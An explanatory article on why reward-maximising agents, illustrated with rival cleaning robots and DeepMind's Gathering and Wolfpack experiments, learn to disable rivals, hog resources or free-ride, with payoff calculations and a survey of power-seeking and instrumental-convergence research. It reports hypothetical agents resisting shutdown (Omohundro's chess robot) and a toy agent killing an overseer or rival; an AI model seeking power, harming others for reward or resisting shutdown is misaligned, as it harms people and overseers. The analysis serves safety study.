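# Competition between cleaning robots and other agents sharing a space: how individual rewards can lead to destructive behaviour

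## Why might a cleaning robot harm another agent?

When several robots work in one building, each robot's actions affect how much the others can get done. In an office, for example, two cleaning robots, a delivery robot and the staff might all use one corridor, and the three robots might share a single charging point. The office manager scores the cleaners only on the dirt they pick up and the delivery robot only on the parcels it brings on time. The manager doesn't reward harm, but a cleaner may pick up more dirt by staying parked on the charging point or trapping its rival in a side room, and its score includes no penalty for doing so. Whether a robot would come to act this way depends mostly on what its score leaves out and how much it gains from obstructing another robot.

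Researchers call each of these robots an agent: a robot or program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. At each step an agent receives a number, its reward. A cleaner might get 1 for every patch of dirt it picks up and 0 at all other times. The rewards over a whole run add up to the agent's return. Designers usually make later rewards count for less, by means of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

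return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Attacking a rival doesn't itself collect any dirt. Any benefit comes later, when the robot collects dirt that the rival would have taken, so the discount factor γ affects how much an attack is worth to the robot. With γ at 0.99, a patch of dirt collected 100 steps from now is worth about 0.37 of one collected immediately, compared with almost nothing when γ is 0.9.

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose actions from what it observes. In reinforcement learning, the agent learns its policy by trial and error, without being shown the correct action. It tries actions, receives rewards, and comes to prefer the actions that bring more reward. This is useful because a designer who can score how clean a floor is does not need to know the best way to clean it. It also causes problems, because training favours any behaviour that raises the score, including behaviour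 the designer never considered.

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in one environment. In the simplest form they are independent learners, meaning that each learns only from its own reward and treats the other agents as part of the environment. An independent cleaning robot therefore treats another cleaner as a moving obstacle that makes dirt disappear. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained pairs of independent learners and described their independence as a kind of bounded rationality, because neither agent reasons about what the other is learning. Each agent only experiences an environment that changes as the other's policy changes. A cleaning robot trained this way needs no concept of a rival or of harm to learn that it can collect dirt more easily when the other robot has stopped moving.

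### The cleaning robot of 2016

The office-cleaning robot has been a common example in AI safety since *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) used a fictional one to illustrate five kinds of accident, all involving a single robot. The robot might knock over a vase because the direct route is faster. It might switch off its vision so that it finds no messes, or throw out a stray phone because asking people about every item is impractical. It might put a wet mop in an electrical outlet while experimenting, and habits it learned in an office might be dangerous on a factory floor. *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (Olah, 2016), which announced the paper on Google's research blog, called the problems "minor issues today" that would matter for future systems.

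A cleaning robot in a shared office might harm another agent for much the same reason that a robot might break a vase. Suppose a designer rewards a robot only for moving a box across a room, and a vase stands in the way. The robot will probably knock it over. The designer can add a penalty for breaking vases, but the room also has sockets, walls and furniture, and nobody can list everything a robot might damage. A reward that covers one aspect of a large environment gives no weight to the rest, so an agent that maximises it may cause a lot of disruption for a tiny gain.

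Amodei and colleagues (2016) argued that avoiding side effects is a stand-in for avoiding negative externalities. An externality is a cost or benefit that an agent's action brings to others and that its own reward leaves out. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives pollution, overfishing and traffic as the classic cases. Amodei and colleagues wrote, "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it." On this view, a robot's changes to a room are a problem only if they leave somebody else worse off.

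The same paper shows that a penalty meant to prevent side effects can give a robot a reason to interfere with other agents. A crude version penalises the robot for any difference between the room's present state and its state at the start. A robot with that penalty would resist all changes, including those made by other agents, so in the shared office it would have a reason to stop the delivery robot from putting down parcels. A better penalty compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still, so the robot isn't penalised for other agents' changes. This version still has gaps, because standing still isn't always the same as doing nothing, for example when a robot suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box.

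Research on side effects was slow to follow up the point about other agents. Four years after *Concrete Problems*, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) reported that existing work had studied only what a single agent does to its environment. In *Be Considerate*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) started from the remark about externalities and asked how an agent's actions affect what other agents can still do. In one of their examples, an agent takes a tool from a shared shed and carries it for its whole shift, long after it has finished using it. The agent damages nothing, but any other agent that needs the tool has to wait. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024) deals with damage that appears only when several agents act at once. For example, two cleaners might each push a row of chairs into the corridor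 and leave a gap, but the two rows together block the fire exit.

Competition between cleaning robots is a thought experiment that extends the 2016 example of a fictional robot breaking a vase. It is not based on a recorded incident. The vase is in the robot's way, so breaking it is a side effect of taking a shorter route. A second cleaner, however, takes dirt that the first could have collected, so disabling it can directly raise the first robot's score.

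### When self-interest leaves both worse off

The prisoner's dilemma is a standard game-theory model of agents that leave each other worse off by pursuing their own scores. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry traces it to early 1950, when the researchers Flood and Dresher persuaded two colleagues to play a game with this structure a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker explained the idea to an audience of psychologists with a story about two prisoners, who can each stay silent (cooperate with the other) or confess (defect).

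The Prisoner's Dilemma can be set at a charging point just as well as in a prison. Each robot can cooperate by leaving as soon as it has enough charge for the next round, or defect by staying parked there. Each robot has four possible payoffs. The figures below are the ones Leibo and colleagues give for the Prisoner's Dilemma, treated here as rooms cleaned in an hour.

| Payoff | What the two robots do | Rooms cleaned |
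|---|---|---|
| R, the reward | Both share the charging point | 3 each |
| P, the punishment | Both hog it | 1 each |
| T, the temptation | This robot hogs, the other shares | 4 |
| S, the sucker's payoff | This robot shares, the other hogs | 0 |

Hogging gets a robot 4 rooms instead of 3 if the other robot shares, and 1 instead of 0 if the other robot hogs. Each robot therefore does better by hogging, whatever the other does, and each ends up with 1 room when it could have had 3. Mutual hogging is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither robot can gain by changing only its own choice.

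The Prisoner's Dilemma belongs to a wider family. Leibo and colleagues, following earlier work, count a two-player game as a social dilemma when its payoffs meet four conditions:

- R > P: both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.
- R > S: cooperating together beats being the only one to cooperate.
- 2R > T + S: steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other.
- T > R (greed) or P > S (fear), or both: each player has some reason to defect.

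The condition on turn-taking is the least obvious. Suppose a robot with the charging point to itself could clean 7 rooms while the other cleaned none. The robots would do better to alternate days, averaging 3.5 rooms each, than to share the charging point and clean 3 each. Most reasoning about the Prisoner's Dilemma needs only the order of the payoffs, but this condition adds them, so they must be measured in a quantity such as rooms cleaned or return.

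Greed and fear sound like feelings, but here they are subtractions. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*, a study of cooperation among organisations, reserves the two words for differences between payoffs: greed is what an agent gains by exploiting a cooperator, T − R, and fear is what it loses by cooperating with a defector when it could have defected too, P − S. Three well-known games combine them differently, again with the figures of Leibo and colleagues:

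| Game | R | S | T | P | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Chicken resembles two robots meeting head-on in a narrow corridor. Each does better if the other backs up, but if neither does, both are stuck. Stag Hunt resembles two robots cleaning under a heavy sofa that neither can lift alone. Cooperating is best for both, and the only risk is that the partner doesn't turn up. A reliable promise to cooperate therefore solves the Stag Hunt, because a robot whose partner will cooperate gains nothing by defecting. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a robot still does better by hogging one room, even when its partner is sure to cooperate.

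A real robot makes hundreds of small movements to hog a charging point or to give way, so Leibo and colleagues apply the words "cooperate" and "defect" to whole policies rather than single actions. They choose a measurable behaviour, which for the office could be the time a robot stays on the charging point after its battery is full. They classify policies below one threshold as cooperating and policies above a higher one as defecting, then play the policies against one another. The average returns give the values of R, P, S and T. If the four conditions hold, the situation is a sequential social dilemma. This was often the case in their test, a game in which two agents collected apples and could knock each other out of play. Studying whole policies also takes account of skill, which the four-payoff table leaves out. Standing aside in a corridor and blocking it both take some coordination,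 and an agent may find one much easier to learn than the other.

### Removing, exhausting and shirking

Individual rewards can lead to three kinds of failure. In the simplest, one agent disables, traps or obstructs another and collects the reward the other would have received.

Agents can also exhaust a common-pool resource, which is a stock that anyone can draw on and that overuse can destroy. For example, the office might keep a rack of spare batteries that wear out early if the robots keep draining them completely. A robot that drains one more battery gets all of the extra cleaning time but shares the damage with the other robots.

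Robots can also shirk by free-riding on a public good, which is something that benefits everyone whether or not they helped provide it. Suppose the manager scores each of two robots on the state of its own rooms at the end of the day. A clean corridor is then a public good for both robots, because people's shoes carry less dirt into the rooms. A robot is free-riding if it benefits from the clean corridor but leaves all the sweeping there to the other robot.

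How a cleaning robot is rewarded determines whether it is more likely to harm another agent or neglect shared space. If it is rewarded for each patch of dirt it cleans, it has an incentive to get rid of a competing agent. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* notes that even a single robot rewarded for cleaning might create messes to earn more reward. A robot rewarded for how clean its own rooms are would benefit from another agent's help, but would neglect the corridor.

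Harm that increases a cleaning robot's reward is different from an accident. If a cleaner rams the delivery robot because its sensors missed it, better sensors fix the problem, but they would help a robot that gains reward by trapping its rival to do so more effectively. The behaviour does not require malice either. Manheim (2019), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, defined failures among several optimising agents without requiring any of them to behave maliciously. Indifference is a milder case. A cleaner that leaves a wet floor for the delivery robot to skid on gains very little by it, so a small penalty should be enough to prevent this. When the harm itself increases the cleaner's reward, the penalty has to outweigh the gain, which depends on such things as how much dirt there is and how long the rival stays away.

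*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures by whether the agents have the same objectives and whether anyone wants them to cooperate. Miscoordination is failure among agents that want the same thing. To demonstrate it, Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on American rules for letting emergency vehicles pass, under which drivers pull over to the right, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. Conflict is failure to cooperate among agents whose objectives partly overlap and partly differ. Collusion is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants, as when the robots of two rival cleaning firms both learn to work slowly because the office pays by the hour. Hammond and colleagues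 treat incompetence separately, among seven risk factors that also include poor information and a lack of trust. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on collusion among language-model agents in simulated markets, uses the same division into miscoordination, conflict and collusion.

Exhausting a resource and shirking shared work both count as conflict, and removing a rival mostly does. Hammond and colleagues define conflict as any outcome, among agents with mixed motives, that could be improved for one agent without making another worse off. That includes two cleaners that keep disabling each other, but it may not include a cleaner that disables the other and then has the floor to itself, because any arrangement that helped the victim would leave the attacker worse off. If the floor holds a fixed amount of dirt that the robots will collect in any case, one robot's gain is exactly the other's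 loss, and there is no social dilemma (R equals P). Even then, a robot can gain by attacking the other, and the office is left with a broken robot.

Making cleaning robots more capable may not stop them from harming each other. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another, but conflict and collusion may get worse, since more capable agents are better at pursuing objectives that clash. Who sets the objectives matters more. An office that owns both robots can score them on the state of the whole floor, which turns a conflict into a coordination problem, but no single manager can do this if the robots belong to two different contractors.

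## When does removing a rival pay?

A cleaning robot gains by disabling another cleaner when the extra dirt it can then collect is worth more than the dirt it could have collected during the attack. The example below illustrates this with invented, round numbers.

Two robots clean one floor for 12 minutes. Six units of dirt appear every minute, and a robot earns 1 point for each unit it collects, up to 5 a minute. Dirt still on the floor when the minute ends earns nothing, because people have trodden it into the carpet. A robot can also disable its rival by fetching a heavy box and pinning the rival against a wall with it. This takes 2 minutes, during which the attacker cleans nothing and the rival keeps cleaning. The staff take 10 minutes to free a pinned robot.

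If both robots clean, they split the dirt and each collects 3 units a minute, or 36 over 12 minutes. If only one attacks, it collects nothing for 2 minutes and then 5 units a minute for 10 minutes, a total of 50. Its victim cleans alone for the first 2 minutes, collects 10 units and then collects nothing more. If both attack, neither cleans for 2 minutes, and then one of them, at random, pins the other. The winner collects 50 units and the loser 0, so each collects 25 on average.

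| Points for this robot | The other cleans | The other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| This robot cleans | 36 (R) | 10 (S) |
| This robot attacks | 50 (T) | 25 (P) |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. A robot gets 14 points more by attacking than by cleaning if the other cleans, and 15 more if the other attacks, but if both attack, each has an expected score of only 25, compared with 36 if both clean. The game also meets the condition that taking turns attacking must be worse than both cleaning, because two cleaning robots collect 72 points between them, while an attacker and its victim collect 60.

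A lone attacker gains 14 points, its victim loses 26, and the office loses 12 units of cleaning. Only one robot is cleaning at any time, and it can't keep up with six units a minute, so one unit is left uncleaned in each of the 12 minutes. If both robots attack, the office loses 22 units.

The fear in this example comes from the even chance of winning a fight. A robot may get 10 minutes alone with the dirt if it fights back, but not if it keeps cleaning. Leibo and colleagues give a similar explanation for the fear in their apple-collecting game. Two aggressive agents keep knocking each other out in turn, so each gets some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one gets none.

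### How long must the rival stay away?

Let a be what a robot earns per minute when it shares the floor, and b what it earns alone. An attack takes k minutes and removes the rival for L minutes. Attacking a peaceful rival pays when

(b − a) × L > a × k

The left side is the extra reward the robot earns while the rival is gone, and the right side is the reward it gives up while attacking. In the example, the robot earns 20 extra points (2 a minute for 10 minutes) and gives up 6 (3 a minute for 2 minutes), for a net gain of 14. With the other numbers unchanged, the attack produces a net gain only if the rival is gone for more than 3 minutes.

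This condition applies only to greed. Fear gives a robot a reason to fight only if the removal lasts more than 4 minutes, because a robot that joins a fight gives up the 5 points a minute it could have collected while its rival fetched a box. If the staff freed a pinned robot after 3.5 minutes, attacking a peaceful rival would still pay but fighting an aggressive one would not, which would make the game Chicken.

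Even an unreliable attack can raise the robot's expected score. If a failed attempt loses the robot only the 2 minutes, the attack needs to succeed just over 30% of the time, since 30% of 20 points equals the 6 points lost.

A third robot weakens the incentive to attack. Three peaceful robots would each collect 2 units a minute. If one pinned another, the attacker would gain 6 points over the 12 minutes, but the bystander would gain 12, because it would have one fewer competitor the whole time and would never stop cleaning. Each robot therefore does best if a second robot pins the third.

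### Abundance and discounting

When there is more dirt, a robot gives up more while attacking. Once there is more dirt than one robot can handle, any further dirt also reduces the benefit of being alone.

| Dirt per minute | Each earns when sharing | One earns alone | Removal must last more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 minutes |
| 6 | 3 | 5 | 3 minutes |
| 8 | 4 | 5 | 8 minutes |
| 9 | 4.5 | 5 | 18 minutes |
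| 12 | 5 | 5 | no length is enough |

With 12 units a minute, each robot can collect its maximum of 5 even with the other present. The payoffs become R 60, T 50, P 25 and S 10, which is a Stag Hunt. There is no longer a greed motive, since a robot that attacks a peaceful rival loses 10 points. The fear motive remains, because a robot whose rival attacks still scores 15 points more by attacking too. Attacking is the better choice if the chance that the other robot will attack is above 40%. Abundance therefore makes peace stable when robots expect it, but does little to prevent fighting when they already expect an attack.

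When a removal lasts 10 minutes, greed disappears at about 8.3 units of dirt a minute, somewhat below the rate needed to keep both robots fully busy. At 5 units a minute or fewer, one robot can collect everything, so a lone attack doesn't reduce the total cleaned, and a manager who looked only at that total wouldn't notice it.

To see how much discounting takes off the value of an attack, suppose the robot applies its discount factor γ once a minute, with the first minute at full weight. Compared with peaceful cleaning, attacking a peaceful rival changes its return by

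−3(1 + γ) + 2(γ² + γ³ + … + γ¹¹)

With a discount factor γ of 0.5, the attack loses about 3.5 points. It breaks even at about 0.79, gains about 4.9 points at 0.9, and gains the full 14 without discounting. So the more a robot values future rewards, the more it gains from attacking, which is awkward for designers because they usually want robots to plan ahead.

A long removal can't make up for heavy discounting. Even if the staff never freed the victim, attacking would be worthwhile only if γ² × 5 were more than 3, which requires a discount factor γ above about 0.77. Heavier discounting also weakens the motive to attack out of fear. At a factor of 0.5, a robot does better to keep cleaning even while its rival fetches the box, because 5 points a minute now outweigh an even chance of being alone later.

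The effect of a discount factor depends on the length of a time step. A robot that applies a factor of 0.99 every second has a factor of about 0.55 per minute, so it would lose reward by attacking. It would need a factor of roughly 0.996 per second to break even.

### Agents that want different things

A delivery robot gains nothing from collecting dirt, but it still competes with cleaning robots for the corridor and the charging point. This is an example of instrumental convergence. Agents with very different goals may all pursue things such as energy, space and staying switched on, because these are useful for almost any goal.

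Omohundro (2007) gave an early version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives*, describing "drives" that sufficiently advanced AI systems would have unless designers explicitly counteracted them, including drives to protect themselves and to acquire resources. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, a conference talk transcript, used the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot has a reason to resist being switched off, because it could then play no more chess. Space, time, free energy and matter help with nearly every goal, and a goal such as winning at chess gives the robot no reason to care whom it hurts in getting them.

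*Toy model*, a short online post, illustrates the same reasoning on a grid. One agent has the goal of getting exactly one box onto a marked square, and another earns a reward for every box it pushes there. If the box-pusher is capable enough and the other agent is limited, the box-pusher runs the other over, though it earns nothing for the killing, and then delivers the boxes one by one. *Toy model* also varies the box-pusher's goal and finds that in a simple setting the behaviour depends a lot on the situation. It argues that different goals lead to the same behaviour more often in richer, more competitive environments.

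Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned Omohundro's argument into a set of theorems. Their model divides the world into regions, and an agent scores each region's final state and adds up the scores. The agent can spend resources in any region, and some actions produce more resources than they use. If the agent is indifferent to one region, and resources from it would allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could otherwise reach, then every optimal plan takes resources from that region. This is because a plan that leaves the region alone gives up the better result and gets nothing in return.

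A second theorem covers an agent that cares only a little about the region. It still takes the resources if it gains more elsewhere than the most it could lose by changing the region. The condition for attacking a rival cleaner has the same form, except that the loss is cleaning time.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with a world made of bits. The agent's goal is to have as many 1s as possible, and it can destroy a bit to gain energy or spend energy to flip one. If the bits in one region don't count towards that goal and there are enough 0s elsewhere to flip, the agent destroys every bit in that region, or all but one. They also conclude that an agent will trade or otherwise cooperate with its neighbours only while doing so brings in more than taking their resources by force.

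The theorems describe one agent and treat all others as part of its environment. To study competition directly, researchers needed a measure of how useful a position is to an agent whose goal they don't know. Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed one in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), which defines power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals. A position's power is calculated by averaging the best return an agent could get from it across many randomly drawn reward functions. A charging point in the middle of a building would score high and a dead-end corridor low.

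Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, extended the measure to two agents with unrelated random goals in a maze of 31 cells. One agent, representing a human, learned its policies first and then stopped learning. The other, representing a powerful AI, learned its best response to each of those policies. Harris and simonsdsuo then calculated each agent's power for every pair of positions and correlated the two sets of figures. A correlation of −1 would mean that the better a pair of positions is for one agent, the worse it is for the other.

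| Discount factor | Agents can pass through each other | Agents block each other |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (short-sighted) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 (far-sighted) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The correlation was negative in all four cases, although the goals were unrelated. Blocking reduced the conflict between short-sighted agents, because both lost options when they stood side by side and so shared an interest in keeping apart. It made the conflict between far-sighted agents worse. The AI agent's power was highest when it was two steps away from being able to shut the human agent in a dead-end corridor. This position became valuable rather suddenly once the discount factor passed about 0.9.

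The corridor result is consistent with the two-cleaner calculation, where attacking also becomes worthwhile only above a certain discount factor. It is fairly weak evidence, because it comes from one maze and the human agent never adapts to the AI agent, which makes the human agent unusually easy to exploit. The figures also measure how useful a position would be across random goals, not how often an agent with a particular goal would trap the other.

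Jacob Stavrianos, working with Turner, proved a related result for constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same total. He defined a player's power as the best it could expect to do, averaged over its possible goals, given how the others play. The players' powers then add up to at least the fixed total, and to exactly that total only when everyone is playing a best response. Two beginners at chess both have the power to win, because each could exploit the other's mistakes. As they improve, the excess over the fixed total disappears, and one player can gain only as much power as the other loses. Two cleaners on a floor with very little dirt are close to this situation, but with six units a minute they aren't, because when they fight, some of the dirt goes to neither of them.

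Power isn't always scarce in this way. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that they would accept any topping one of them suggested. Each friend has complete power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney thinks it plausible that power becomes at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't defer to each other. Cleaning robots that learn only from their own rewards have no reason to defer unless doing so increases those rewards.

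### What the argument assumes

The argument for attacking a rival, whether it competes for dirt or for a corridor, depends on four assumptions: the resource is scarce, the agent can harm the rival, the agent would face little retaliation, and it gives no weight to the rival's interests.

Scarcity depends on how much an agent can use as well as on how much there is. The cleaners stop competing when there is a lot of dirt because neither can collect more than 5 units a minute. The agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model can nearly always use more, so having plenty of resources elsewhere doesn't protect a region from it. To show that such an agent would leave a region alone, one has to show that it would lose more than it gained by taking the resources there. Cleaners in an office with plenty of dirt may also still compete if there is only one charging point.

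The harmful action has to be physically possible, and the agent has to find it. A robot too weak to move the box can't pin anyone. One that learns by trial and error must also happen to perform the whole manoeuvre, losing 2 minutes of cleaning each time, before it can learn that doing so increases its total reward. Training may therefore never reach the policy with the highest return. Turner makes a stronger version of this point in a note above Stavrianos's post, where he calls it a misconception to treat a reward as specifying an agent's goal, since a reward only shapes whatever behaviour the agent produces during training.

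Retaliation can reverse the result. Suppose the example lasts 24 minutes and the victim, once free, pins the first robot in return. Each robot then earns 50 points in one half and 10 in the other. That total of 60 is 12 less than the 72 each would have earned without any attacks. The prospect of retaliation protects only robots that can hit back, and only if the attacker's discounting lets it take the second half into account. Tarsney makes a similar distinction for AI agents in general. Knowing that power is useful may be little help in predicting what an agent will do in a world of many powerful agents, where seeking power is risky. It is more helpful when an agent has a good chance of getting near-absolute power.

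The most disputed assumption is that the agent gives no weight to others. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that proponents of instrumental convergence don't distinguish between the claim that something would help an agent reach its goals and the claim that the agent will pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Turner and colleagues conjectured that far-sighted optimal agents tend to gather resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". Thorstad replies that their theorems don't establish this. The theorems show that having more options is better across most ways of reassigning rewards to outcomes, but a particular agent acts on the rewards it actually has.

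Thorstad also offers a test case, a world in which an agent can be switched off. He replaces the "off" state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting different sheep, which the agent can enter but never leave. Because the network contains so many options, the same theorems imply that most agents should prefer it to the rest of the world. Thorstad argues that if this prediction seems absurd, then counting options is not a good guide to whether an agent would resist being switched off.

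Thorstad's objection seems strong against predictions about AI systems in general, but much weaker against predictions about the two cleaners. His bank robbery example works because he has other values to weigh against the money. A robot that earns points only for dirt has nothing else to weigh, and because its reward is known, the calculation doesn't rely on randomly drawn goals. The objection is stronger for systems that have learned from human writing, because they may have picked up something like the scruples Thorstad describes.

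Giving weight to others may not be enough to protect each of them. *Toy model* describes an agent whose only aim is to keep both of its overseers safe, or one if it can't protect both. It would still kill one overseer if it expected the two to take dangerous risks and if the killing would prevent this and save the other.

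## What did learning agents do when they could remove each other?

Agents trained by trial and error learn to attack one another without any reward for attacking, at least in simple games where food is scarce. The best-known evidence comes from Gathering, a small grid world that Leibo and colleagues built at the AI company DeepMind. It is much like the example of the two cleaners, with apples in place of dirt and a beam in place of the heavy box.

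Two players walk around the grid and earn 1 point for each apple they collect. A collected apple disappears and grows back after a fixed number of steps. A player can also fire a beam straight ahead. A player hit twice is tagged and leaves the game for a fixed time. Tagging doesn't change either player's score, so the only reason to tag a rival is to have the apples to oneself for a while.

At each step a player sees a coloured picture of the squares around it, up to 15 squares ahead, and picks one of eight actions. It can step in any of four directions, turn left or right, fire the beam or stand still. A game lasts 1,000 steps. The players cannot send each other messages.

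### How an unrewarded attack gains value

Gathering is a Markov game, the standard mathematical description of several agents acting in one environment. A Markov game has a set of possible states, and each player has a set of actions and a reward function. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and every player's action. The Prisoner's Dilemma is a Markov game with a single state. In Gathering, the state includes where the players and apples are and how soon any missing ones will return. Each player sees only part of the state, so Leibo and colleagues also specify an observation function that determines what each player sees in each state.

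Each player in Gathering was an independent learner with its own deep Q-network. This is a neural network that estimates Q(s, a), the return an agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then keeps choosing the actions it rates highest. Training repeatedly corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward that followed the action, s′ is the next situation, and max Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action available there. The learning rate α controls the size of each correction, and γ is the discount factor, 0.99 per step by default.

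A shot always has r = 0, but it can gain value through the term for the next situation. If the shot removes the rival, the agent is alone with the apples, and it learns to rate that situation highly after collecting a few apples undisturbed. The correction then raises its estimate for firing when a rival is in line. The first of the two hits gains value in the same way, because it leaves the rival one hit from removal. The calculation does not include harm to the other player.

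Agents in Gathering can also discover the attack far more easily than a cleaner could discover the heavy-box trick. They start by choosing every action at random, so each fires on about one step in eight and sometimes tags its rival by chance. The share of random actions falls to 10% as training continues.

### Scarce apples and long removals

Leibo and colleagues varied how long apples took to grow back and how long a tagged player stayed out of the game. They trained agents for 40 million steps, the equivalent of 40,000 games. They then measured aggression by the beam-use rate, which is the number of times an agent fired its beam divided by the time both players were in the game. Without that division, an agent that was out for half the game would seem less aggressive only because it had fewer chances to fire.

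Agents became more aggressive when apples grew back slowly and when a tagged player stayed away for longer. Leibo and colleagues call the length of removal the "conflict-cost" because a longer removal hurts the loser more, but it also gives the winner more time alone with the apples. Differences in aggression between the environments appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When the rate of beam use changed with further training, it almost always rose.

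These results point in the same direction as the two-cleaner calculation, which assumed robots that had already worked out their best policy. Gathering is useful evidence because its agents started with no knowledge of the game and didn't reason about each other, yet still ended up fighting under roughly the conditions in which fighting earns an agent more reward.

### Turning trained policies into a payoff table

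A high beam-use rate doesn't by itself establish that the agents face a social dilemma. That depends on the payoffs R, P, S and T, which Leibo and colleagues estimated by matching trained agents against each other:

1. They took policies trained with plentiful apples and short removals as the cooperators, and policies trained with scarce apples and long removals as the defectors.
2. They drew two pairs of policies at random, each with one cooperator and one defector, so that either player could be given either kind of policy.
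3. For a chosen apple regrowth time and removal time, they matched the policies against each other for one game.
4. They entered the two returns in the matching cell of a two-by-two table. The return of a defector facing a cooperator, for example, counts towards T, and the cooperator's return counts towards S.
5. They repeated this with new draws until the figures in the cells settled.

The result is an empirical payoff matrix, a table like the one for the charging point but with measured returns instead of assumed ones. The formal definition of a sequential social dilemma also uses this matrix. Such a dilemma consists of a Markov game and two non-overlapping sets of policies, one labelled cooperation and the other defection. The long-run payoffs from at least one starting state must meet the four conditions for a social dilemma.

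Some versions of Gathering weren't social dilemmas at all. Most of those that were turned out to be Prisoner's Dilemmas.

The cooperators had learned in worlds where attacks were rare, so they may have had little practice at dodging. A peaceful agent that had learned to dodge would probably lose less to an aggressor, which would raise S and weaken the fear motive. The matrix therefore gives the payoffs for only two particular kinds of trained agent, and other peaceful policies might do better.

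### Wolfpack and the effect of larger networks

In Wolfpack, a second game from the same experiments, two wolves chase a prey. When one wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a set distance of it, called the capture radius, receives a reward. Each wolf receives more if both are within the radius, which Leibo and colleagues explain by saying that two wolves can protect a carcass from scavengers better than one. Defecting in this game means hunting alone.

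Wolves hunted together more often when the bonus for a joint capture was larger and when the capture radius was wider. Some learned to find each other first and then hunt as a pair, while others learned to find the prey and wait beside it for their partner. The empirical payoff matrices for Wolfpack included Prisoner's Dilemmas, Chicken and Stag Hunts.

Leibo and colleagues then changed the agents instead of the environment, and compared how often they defected in each game.

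| Change to the agents | Attacks in Gathering | Lone hunting in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Higher discount factor (more patient) | More | More |
| Larger store of past experience | Fewer | Less |
| Larger neural network | More | Less |

The effect of patience fits the two-cleaner calculation, in which a higher discount factor made an attack worth more. In Gathering, the effect disappeared when apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them.

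The network learns from a store of experience, which is a rolling record of recent steps. The default store held 100,000 steps and the larger one held a million. An agent with a larger store trains on more examples of its rival's behaviour, which could help it both aim and dodge. Leibo and colleagues think it helps more with dodging. In Wolfpack, the extra experience gives the wolves more chances to learn to hunt together.

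Of the three changes, only network size had opposite effects in the two games. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to how hard each behaviour is to learn. An agent can pick apples while almost ignoring the other player, but to tag a rival it has to track a moving target, face it and hit it twice. A small network may learn only to pick apples. In Wolfpack, a wolf can hunt alone without taking its partner into account, but hunting together needs a larger network.

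This is good evidence against the claim that more capable agents are always more aggressive. A larger network made the agents better at learning complicated behaviour, but whether that behaviour was harmful depended on the game. The payoff table can't show this difference, because both games can produce a Prisoner's Dilemma. A larger store of experience also gave agents more to learn from, yet it made them less aggressive in Gathering.

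For cleaning robots, it matters which behaviour is harder to carry out. If trapping a rival takes precise timing and sharing a floor doesn't, more capable robots may be more dangerous. The opposite could be true in a narrow corridor, where robots need to coordinate to let each other pass and any robot can cause a jam by stopping. Once a network is large enough to learn both behaviours, making it larger will probably matter less than which behaviour earns more reward.

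### Were the agents hostile?

Some press coverage presented Gathering as a warning about future robots. In the Fortune article *Google is Studying How Robots Will Collaborate*, Morris (2017) concluded that smart robots "have no inherent hesitation to harm one another" and presumably none to harm a human who gets in their way. Morris also reported the Wolfpack result and noted that designers could give robots rules that override their narrow goals.

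The first part of that conclusion correctly describes the reward, which had no penalty for tagging. The agents' only reason to hold back was the apples they missed while aiming. This doesn't show that they were hostile. The same learning rule produced mostly peaceful agents when apples were plentiful, and an agent that attacked for its own sake would have kept firing.

Extending the result to humans goes well beyond the experiment. No person took part, and "harm" meant that a coloured square left the screen for a while and came back undamaged. The designers also gave the agents a weapon, and using it was one of only eight possible actions. The agents were tiny by current standards. Their default networks had two layers of 32 units, or about 34,000 weights if the layers are fully connected. They trained in pairs, so no third player could profit from a fight between the other two.

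DeepMind described the work more as social science than as a forecast about robots. In *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, a summary for general readers, Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017) compared the trained agents to "homo economicus", the perfectly self-interested person of economic models. They hoped such agents could help people test policies for systems such as traffic and the economy. In the technical paper, Leibo and colleagues made a narrower comparison with people, limited to whatever part of cooperation comes from habit rather than conscious deliberation.

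### Locking tools away from opponents

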